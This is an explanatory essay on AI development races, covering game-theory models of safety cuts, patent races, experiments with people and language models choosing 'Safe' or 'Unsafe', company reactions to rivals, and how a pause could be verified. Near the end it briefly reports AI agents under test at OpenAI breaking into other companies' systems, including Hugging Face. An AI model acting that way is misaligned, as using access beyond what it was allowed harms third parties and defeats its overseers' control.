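In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and could therefore develop missiles slowly. In the published version, they say instead that Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength to make the United States give up. The model is consistent with both accounts, so the Soviet case is a weak test of it.

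Sputnik was a genuine display of strength. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, each side knew the other had a satellite programme. But the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he made the delayed Vanguard project a priority again. An American launch attempt failed in December, but the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

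This is good evidence that a display can make a close rival speed up. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues do not show that the United States took fewer precautions in response. They also acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from 1971 until it dismantled the weapons in 1990–1991. It assembled its first bomb in 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but no rival began a race. Secrecy may have helped prevent one, although it is hard to say who would have raced, since the superpowers already had enormous arsenals and none of South Africa's neighbours had a comparable programme. For the same reasons, South Africa is an odd example of close rivals.

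Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil have not built nuclear weapons, although they have the technical ability to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such states know they are too far behind for a race to be worthwhile. But these states also receive civilian nuclear technology and would risk retaliation if they broke the treaty, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of that knowledge.

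The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939–1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent much more and became more secretive, but it also entered the war during that time, which raised enmity. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown, however, that this was improbable.

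All these cases come from the people who built the model, and none includes a measure of how much safety the rivals gave up. They show that hidden and visible strength can each provoke a race, but not which happens more often or how decisive a race must be before openness does more harm than good.

### Matched animals and matched developers

Openness has much the same two effects in Maynard Smith and Parker's model of mistaken estimates, where more accurate estimates prevent fights between unequal rivals but make fights between equals more common.

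In the sequential assessment game, evenly matched animals fight longest because they are still finding out which is stronger, so better information shortens the contest. In the race model, rivals that already know they are equal cut safety because giving up a little of it might win the race, and better information would not stop them.

The race models also don't let the weaker party withdraw, which is its main option in an animal contest. Every team stays in the race and chooses only how careful to be. A convincing display can still make the race safer, because a team with a clear lead can take more precautions without falling behind, but the weaker team remains ready to overtake if the leader becomes too cautious.

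### Where AI developers stand

The leading American developers are close by most independent measures, perhaps only weeks or months apart. Whether that gap is small in the model depends on how much time a developer could save by cutting safety. Suppose dropping every precaution would save six months, and the leader is six weeks ahead. Its lead in the model's units is then about 0.23. If luck played no part, the leader could be completely safe only if enmity was no higher than 0.23. With an enmity of 0.5, it would accept a 54% risk of disaster.

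Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity may be high because the rivals are already hostile or because the loser would suffer greatly from the winner's new power. American AI companies have little reason for high enmity if they compete only for customers, since a company in second place can still do well. Several of their leaders have also backed Amodei's call to slow frontier development. But this support is weak evidence of low enmity because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, critics warn that government intervention to slow development could mainly protect companies that are already ahead.

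On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or speed limit. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies could sign such an agreement whatever they thought of one another.

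Enmity is probably higher between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the 2013 model, a government that would accept a 20% risk of disaster to prevent a rival's safe victory has an enmity of at least 0.2. At an enmity of 0.2, equal rivals cut safety only if decisiveness is above 10. At 0.5, which corresponds to accepting a 50% risk, they cut safety if decisiveness is above 4.

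Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes many new AI models, which developers improve partly by using more computing power. But an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy new knowledge. If so, a small lead would rarely decide the outcome.

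Gan's model includes a similar measure, which is how sensitive the contest is to small differences in speed. Gan assumes that three racing developers each put half their computing power into making their models more capable, and works out how sensitive the contest must be to make this worthwhile. In the main scenario, where racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common pace. This estimate is not evidence that the real race is so decisive, because Gan chose the sensitivity to produce a fast race.

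Decisiveness may also rise over time. While companies compete mainly for customers, a company a few weeks behind can catch up with its next model. If recursive self-improvement were near, a lead of a few weeks might decide the race, and enmity would rise too. Openness about strength could then go from modestly helpful to dangerous.

The leading companies already know that they are close to one another. More precise benchmarks probably would not reveal a lead large enough to let one of them relax, and hiding future scores would not remove the knowledge they have. The benefit of openness is more likely to come from companies further behind, if better information persuades them that cutting safety would not help them catch up.

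### Openness about methods and speed

Openness about strength differs from openness about methods. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No company can then get ahead by working faster, so each slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together. In the main scenario, three developers get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 69 months at that pace, compared with 18 months when racing. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

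The race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also leave out time. *Racing to Ruin* points out that teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot watch one another and respond. Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, and openness helps. Two companies can both hold back because each expects that if it is seen racing, the other will race too. If companies can hide their newest models, one can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out, which makes restraint harder to sustain. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if hidden progress becomes visible soon enough. Restraint here depends on knowing whether a rival is still holding back, and two companies could learn that without finding out which of them is stronger.

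## What competitors do when they see they are behind

An animal that finds it is weaker leaves the contest. Economists have long studied whether firms that fall behind do the same, mainly in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the profit.

### Why a laggard may quit at once

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny lead can settle a patent race. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. A firm racing alone would make a profit, but two firms that both raced to the end would each expect a loss.

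Suppose one firm starts slightly earlier than its rival. If both keep going, the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even if the rival stays. From then on the leader will never leave, so the rival, which still expects a loss, has to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival leaves at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

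This result holds only if the follower can never get ahead. If research has two stages, a follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader, which can give it a reason to stay in the race. It may also stay if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay.

To study delays in learning about a rival's progress, Fudenberg and his co-authors let each firm advance one or two steps per period without seeing its rival's current move. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to one step per period. If the firms are level and close to the finish, both take two steps per period.

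When the gap is one step, neither firm can afford to be predictable. Suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader has three steps left. By the paper's formulas, the leader sprints 57% of the time to avoid being caught. The follower quits 89% of the time and otherwise sprints. If the prize doubles, the leader sprints 82% of the time and the follower only 5%. (The paper states that a larger prize makes the follower try harder too, but its own formulas give the opposite result here.)

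Halving the delay halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes. As the delay approaches zero, any lead makes the follower quit. In this model, better displays of progress end races early, just as assessment ends contests between animals early.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner depends not only on each firm's position but also on how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Parker's rule for animals similarly combines motivation with strength. According to *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), when research is uncertain, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

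In the disk-drive industry, by contrast, firms that trailed the leader innovated more, according to *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where many firms had entered, as one would expect if rivalry caused it.

AI developers that fall behind have more reason to stay in the race than the firms in the 1983 model, because second place is worth having and they can catch up with one good AI model or by copying a rival's method.

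### Why a laggard gambles

A competitor that is behind but not yet ready to quit may take risks that a leader would avoid. In American football, a losing team throws a long "Hail Mary" pass in the last seconds because an ordinary play would not save it. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which each side can make steady progress or try something with an uncertain result. At any moment, the current leader may win or either side may drop out.

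The follower always chooses the uncertain option, however poor its average return, because steady progress would never close the gap. It quits once it is too far behind. The leader chooses steady progress if the uncertain option is slower on average. If the uncertain option is slightly faster on average, the leader also chooses it when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to make the follower quit.

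Liu's equations also give the gap at which a follower should quit. Suppose the gamble is as fast as steady work on average, but luck typically moves the gambler about three and a half months forwards or back over a year. Suppose also that the leader will win after two years on average, and that its expected winnings per month are five times its monthly spending. If we ignore interest, the follower should quit when it is 5.7 months behind. If the prize doubles, it should continue until it is 8 months behind.

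The gamble in this model affects only the gambler's own progress. A developer might also gamble by deploying a technology before learning how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this choice for two rival states. A laggard that is moderately hostile to its rival, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up, while one that is both very hostile and fairly capable deploys early.

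A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader is certain to win safely if the laggard waits. Let w be the chance that a hasty deployment wins the race for the laggard, d the chance that it causes a shared disaster, and e the laggard's enmity. The laggard should gamble if

e > d/(w + d).

If the risk of disaster is 10%, enmity has to be above 0.25 when the chance of winning is 30%, and above 0.67 when it is only 5%.

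When a hostile and capable laggard catches up, the shared risk falls, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble and can wait until it understands the technology better. Showing such a laggard that it is behind could therefore be dangerous unless the gap is too large for a gamble to succeed. In the earlier race model, by contrast, closing the gap raised the risk, because close rivals cut safety to get ahead of each other.

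Safety research can also backfire in this model. If rivals are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, they may start using it once research makes it somewhat safer.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a test of such behaviour by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They paired people online and asked each to run a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately:

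| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending in each round. The company in front won 100, and tied companies shared it. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45% risk.

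Players could see their rival's last choice and its exact position, so they knew far more about each other than AI developers do.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and the rates of Unsafe choices at 60% and 90% were almost identical. People appear to have chosen Unsafe more often in the 10% condition, which the researchers added later, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

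The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. In a simple version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when it had just chosen Safe.

The effect of position was weaker and less consistent. In the same simple analysis, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this could easily be chance. A more detailed analysis lets the effect depend on what both players had just done. Its estimates imply the following:

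| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Falling behind encouraged Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and even that effect is statistically significant only if the analysis controls for each player's first choice. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player who was ahead was more likely to choose Unsafe again.

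The researchers' preplanned regression, which allows for differences between pairs, gives weaker evidence for both effects. The p-values are 0.057 for the rival's last choice and 0.064 for position, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some pairs may have been more aggressive than others, which would make each player seem to imitate the other.

The experiment provides stronger evidence that people respond to unsafe behaviour than that they respond to being behind. It cannot show whether players who are behind would withdraw, because nobody could leave the race. The players also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment does not show whether they would have endangered others to catch up.

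### The same game with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the authors. The models differed greatly in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds:

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
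| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but no model reproduced the variety of human behaviour. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and both players chose Safe in the first round of each.

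Position in the race had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last. This pattern reversed when the prompt gave the company's executive a strong appetite for risk, with the model choosing Unsafe 63% of the time when in front and 50% when last.

A model may also choose a move without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The models in the table, which don't include Qwen, may follow the race better, but their choices are still weak evidence of how people or companies would behave.

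### Visible leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, provides evidence from people competing for larger prizes. Teams try to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, and a public leaderboard shows their scores as they submit entries. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined 57 of these contests, which averaged 894 teams and about $30,000 in prizes.

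All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so the researchers fitted a model to the data to estimate what would have happened without one. They found that a leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the strongest competitors.

To check this without relying on the model, Lemus and Marshall ran 44 student contests and randomly assigned half of them a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard attracted more submissions and produced better top scores.

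The model also suggests that a leaderboard encourages work more when the scores of strong competitors vary widely, so that the lead changes more often. This fits the patent-race theory, in which a follower stays in the race if it has a realistic chance of overtaking. The leading AI developers are in much the same position.

A leaderboard can also discourage effort. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants paid for each attempt to produce a better innovation. The quality of each innovation was random, and the best one won a prize. Followers kept trying more often than leaders did, but both tried less as the leading score rose.

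Suppose, for example, that two players are in the final round and an attempt costs a tenth of the prize. The follower should try again as long as it has more than a 10% chance of beating the leading score. The leader already holds a score that may win, so it should stop much sooner, once its score is better than about 55% of attempts.

Hudja and colleagues found that a leaderboard could reduce both the number of attempts and the expected quality of the winning innovation in short contests, where a follower has little time to catch up. A display of strength can therefore restrain a follower, but only when the gap is large compared with the time left. If AI developers do not expect the race to end soon, a gap of a few months is unlikely to restrain those behind.

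These contestants risked little more than time or a small fee. The organisers also wanted more effort, whereas among AI developers more effort may mean escalation.

### How AI developers have reacted

Well-financed AI companies have usually responded to a rival's success by moving faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a month Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google had similar technology but had been cautious about releasing it. In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI products and had created a faster review process. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. The episode is unusually direct evidence that a display led a close rival to relax its precautions.

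The American response to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is harder to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and promised to bring forward some releases. OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, but it had announced the schedule in December. Large American companies kept increasing their spending on data centres, as several had already planned.

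OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. It can't have built the model in that time, so Google's display of capability probably changed OpenAI's priorities more than it changed GPT-5.2.

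The evidence from 2026 is less clear. OpenAI soon followed GPT-6 Astra with a stronger version, but that may have been its normal pace. Anthropic's delay, which it attributed to safety, is not a clear case of a weaker party giving way.

Some companies have stopped competing at the frontier. In March 2024 Inflection AI announced a model that it described as close to OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Adept, whose leaders joined Amazon that June, said that continuing to train its own models would have required a lot of attention to fundraising. In early 2025 the Chinese company 01.AI stopped training its largest models and began building products on DeepSeek's.

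If assessment explained these decisions, distant rivals should have left while close ones stayed. Some cases do not fit:

| Company | Position | Resources | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Close | Very large | Released products sooner |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Close | Large | Concentrated on ChatGPT |
| Inflection, 2024 | Close, by its own account | Much smaller than the leaders' | Left the frontier |
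| xAI, 2023 | Far behind | Access to large sums | Entered the race |
| Meta, 2025 | Behind | Very large | Spent more |

Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025. In June, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and began recruiting researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, had no model when it entered the race in 2023. Both companies had the money to continue, and that seems to explain their behaviour better than how far behind they were.

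This resembles self-assessment in animals, in which a contestant leaves when its own reserves run low. But rivals' displays may have played a part if GPT-4 made investors less willing to finance a small competitor. The table also covers only well-known cases, and companies that did nothing after a rival's launch attract less attention.

A shortage of chips can also look like retreat. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that American restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money. A Chinese developer that trained a smaller model than its American rivals might therefore have done so because it couldn't get enough chips, rather than because it expected to lose.

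Governments that are behind, or that lose part of a lead, have also tended to try harder. President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. The European Union, whose companies were well behind, announced a plan in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. These responses are unlike the withdrawal of a weaker animal, though they don't show that either government reduced safety work.

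## Showing that a developer has stopped

Two AI developers may each be willing to stop if the other does, yet keep racing because neither can tell what the other will do. They would need a way to show that they are holding back. More displays of strength would not help, since the leading companies already know that they are close in capability.

### What the companies have offered

At the Davos meeting of business and political leaders in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

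Amodei's position was less clear. He said that he preferred Hassabis's slower timeline. Transformer also quotes him as saying of a slower pace, "I would prefer that," but the World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript attributes those words to Hassabis, in reply to a hope that AI will take longer to arrive. Amodei said that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with countries such as China to slow down. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he argued, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work it out.

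Firmer offers followed. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That month, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI. On September 12, within a nine-hour span, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

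However, Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that the other three endorsed, that pacing does not mean halting training. He still called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement, which comes closest to a promise to stop but describes only what the company expects it would do.

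### How far a race goes when every stop is visible

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models what rivals need to know about each other to stop. Two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. After stopping, a firm still earns from the technology it has built, but it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. Until both have stopped, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced technology, so a firm cannot remove it by stopping alone.

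Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. Let g be the proportional rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profits, and let h be the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time. If the firm continues for a short time t, it raises all its future profits by a proportion gt but loses them all with probability ht. It should therefore continue while g is greater than h and stop once h reaches g.

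The ceiling is the point where h rises to equal g for two firms that are level. Suppose both are still racing when they reach it. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, which ends the danger. A firm that continues does best if its rival stays where it is, but even then the extra profit would not justify the risk. So neither firm goes past the ceiling.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit is a prize that grows with its own technology, multiplied by its share of the market. Rivalry, written γ, measures how strongly a lead in technology raises that share, much as decisiveness measures how strongly a lead raises the chance of winning. Suppose a firm's technology raises the value of its prize at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. When the firms are level, each has half the market and can gain share only from the other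 half, so

g = 0.3 + γ/2 and h = 0.2e^(0.4t).

Setting these equal gives the ceiling:

t = ln[(0.3 + γ/2)/0.2]/0.4

The last column below adds up the hazard until the firms reach the ceiling.

| Rivalry (γ) | Ceiling | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 78% |

If the two firms could commit to stopping together, they would do best to stop at 1.0 at any level of rivalry, because their shares don't change when both advance together. A rivalry of 1 can therefore raise the chance of disaster from 22% to 78% without giving either firm a larger share.

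Firms may stop before they reach the ceiling. With rivalry of 1, the more advanced firm must stop somewhere between about 1.9 and 3.5. A firm would stop at the lower figure if its rival had never made any progress. But in this example, if one firm has the role of stopping first and the other responds, both go all the way to the ceiling.

Perfect visibility thus prevents an endless race here, but does not make the race safe. The outcome also depends on the hazard growing. If the hazard stayed at 0.2, it would never reach g, and there would be no ceiling. If the hazard started at 0.8 or more, neither firm would begin racing.

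### When news of a stop arrives late

A detection lag is the time between when a developer stops and when its rivals learn that it has. During the lag, the developer that stopped falls behind, and the danger remains because its rivals are still working. Each developer would like the race to end but would rather stop second, so the contest becomes a war of attrition of the kind Maynard Smith analysed in 1974.

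In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing carries a constant hazard of disaster. If time is in years, the hazard is 1 a year, or a 63% chance of disaster in the first year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress reduces them at 25% a year, and both firms discount future profits at 10% a year. If each could see the other stop, both would stop immediately.

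With a lag, racing forever can be stable. Write b for the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, and r for the discount rate. A firm gains by stopping first only if the average lag is shorter than

(h − g + b)/(rg),

which is 15 years in this example. If the lag is longer, endless racing is one stable outcome, although both firms stopping is another. If it is shorter, the race always ends.

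Fifteen years is a surprisingly long limit, since disaster arrives after one year of racing on average. If a firm stopped with a 15-year lag, its rival would have only a one-in-16 chance of noticing in time. Stopping would still be worthwhile, because endless racing makes disaster certain and a safe future is worth ten years of current profits. The limit is shorter for firms that care less about the future, falling to three years at a discount rate of 50% a year.

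A short lag still causes some delay, because each firm hopes to stop second. Suppose news that a firm has stopped takes 0.1 years, or about five weeks, to reach its rival on average. Outlasting the rival is then worth about 0.6 years of current profits. But while both firms race, the value of each firm's future falls at a rate of 7.5 years of current profits per year, so holding out for one extra month cancels the gain. In general, firms overshoot the ceiling by roughly as long as the news takes to arrive, so halving the lag roughly halves the overshoot.

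### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop once it saw the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be one that never stops, whatever it sees. This changes the effect of faster detection, because willing firms can end a race in two ways.

Two developers can stop on the same date without waiting for proof, but each is then tempted to continue a little longer to check that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes it harder to stop together because it shortens the extra time needed to check. If news of a stop arrives within a week, a developer can check by racing for only one more week. If it takes years, checking means racing for years against a rival that may already have stopped, with the danger still present.

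Alternatively, one firm can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster detection of the stop helps here, because a willing rival follows sooner and the first firm spends less time falling behind.

Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop (odds of 0.09), and the other numbers are those of the last example. The paper's formulas then give these results:

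| Average lag | Can willing firms stop together? | Does it pay to stop first? | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Yes | No | Willing firms stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 year | No | No | Both race forever |
| 6 months | No | Yes, if the rival would otherwise race until it sees a stop | Willing firms may stop one after the other |

A partial improvement in monitoring could do harm. Cutting the lag from three years to one removes the only way to stop, although cutting it further, to six months, creates another.

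In this example, trust matters more than fast detection. With a six-month detection lag, the model's upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 90%, and instant detection would lower it only to 30%. If each firm thought there was an even chance that its rival was willing, the limit would be about 1.5% with a one-year lag. Willing firms need so little trust here because the example assumes that racing is very dangerous and the future is very valuable, so the thresholds are not estimates for real companies.

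The model also assumes that a stop is permanent. A real developer could resume within weeks, as Anthropic plans to do after its delay, so its rivals would have to keep checking throughout the pause. Fudenberg and Koh leave that problem to later work.

### What rivals could check

In the model, any news that a rival has stopped is conclusive. Real evidence would be less clear. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. A developer that continued in secret while others paused might also take the lead. The company distinguishes detecting a breach from the harder task of verifying that everyone has complied.

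Several signs could suggest that a developer had stopped, but each would miss something:

| Sign | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| No new models on sale | Models that the company uses only internally |
| No new chips or data centres | Training on chips that the company already has |
| No large training runs in known data centres | Runs elsewhere, and small experiments that improve methods |
| Confirmation from inspectors inside the company | Projects that the company hides from them |

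Data centres are large and hard to hide, but their chips can be used either to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A company that stopped training would still need many of its chips to serve customers, so its data centres could still be busy. For a rival to know that training had stopped, somebody would have to examine what the chips were doing.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a pause in frontier training runs from one that also covers small-scale capabilities research. If only frontier runs were paused, a company could keep finding better methods and then train a much stronger model as soon as the pause ended. Inspectors checking the broader pause would have to judge the purpose of many small projects, some of which might serve both safety and capability.

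Watching for new releases would be a slow way to find out whether a developer had stopped. Suppose a developer that is still racing releases a model every two and a half months on average, at random times, and its rival initially thinks there is an even chance that it has stopped. The rival should raise that chance to only 63% after six weeks without a release, and to 88% after five months. If the leading companies are about six weeks apart, a developer that stopped could lose its lead long before its rival was confident that it had stopped. Releases can also mislead, because a developer that has stopped training may still release a model it finished earlier, and one that is still racing may keep its best model private.

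Inspectors inside the company could learn of a stop much sooner. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Similarly, some banks have government supervisors who work alongside their staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with such evaluators by November (Amodei).

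Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag to days if they were free to report what they saw and rivals trusted them. They would be less useful against a company that ran a secret project in another building or country. An evaluator at Anthropic cannot tell Anthropic whether OpenAI has stopped, so the arrangement has to cover every company whose restraint matters.

A pause would be easier to check than the slower pace that the companies have endorsed, because a single large training run would violate a pause on such runs. A speed limit allows training to continue, so inspectors would need to measure how fast a company was improving its models and agree on a maximum rate. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Enforcing those limits would require this measurement.

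Checking that a developer has stopped may reveal less than checking how strong it is. Inspectors could keep a company's earlier training methods secret while reporting that its chips were not training a new model. But a rival unwilling to stop would learn from that report that it had a chance to overtake. Britain had a similar fear about arms inspections between the world wars.

Technical checks would not be enough without agreed rules. Anthropic notes that the parties to a pause would have to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have built such arrangements for weapons, as in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but developing the equipment and trust took decades. According to Amodei, some agreements between companies would also raise legal problems and need government support.

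### Making a stop believable

A developer that cannot prove it has stopped can still do things that would be expensive if it were lying. CSET describes three kinds of costly signal besides public commitments that tie a sender's hands. The sender pays sunk costs at the start, for example by investing heavily in facilities for testing AI. Instalment costs continue into the future, as when a company submits to regular verification or keeps accounts of how it uses its chips. The sender also pays reducible costs at the start, for example by investing in more interpretable models, but may recover them depending on what it does later.

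As with displays of strength, a sign that a company has stopped is more convincing when a faker would lose more by giving it. A large testing laboratory is expensive, but a company that was still racing could use it too, so it is weak evidence that the company has stopped. A long lease of training chips to outside customers would be more convincing, because a company that was secretly racing would give up computing power it needed, while one that had stopped would earn income from chips it no longer needed. Somebody would still have to check that the customers were genuine and that the company had no other chips.

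Critics of the AI companies have asked for this kind of evidence. After the endorsements of September 12, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain (Berkowitz). Outlook Business reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus had already dismissed Anthropic's June offer as a rhetorical move ahead of the company's stock-market listing.

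The companies have since made some sacrifices. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This gives up a large source of money, but a company can have many reasons to postpone a listing, and OpenAI could still race with money from private investors. The continuing access that Anthropic gives its evaluators is a more direct signal because they could report a broken promise. Anthropic's delay of a few weeks in pre-training is more direct still, but it is a small sacrifice if the company can make up the time later.

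There has been one rough test of whether a visible pause leads a rival to pause too. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

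This is weak evidence about what would happen after a full stop. OpenAI was responding to problems with its own AI models, it paused only part of its work, and it was not offering to stay stopped if Anthropic also stopped. But the episode illustrates an ambiguity that the model leaves out, since a rival that sees a developer stop may conclude that the developer has a problem rather than that both should stop.

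Irving proposes a way to make stopping first less risky. One company would pause work on capabilities, define the pause in its own terms and move the affected staff to safety research and products. It would resume training if other companies did not follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops and gets no response can never resume. A company that could resume would lose less if its rival ignored it, so it would need less trust in that rival to stop first.

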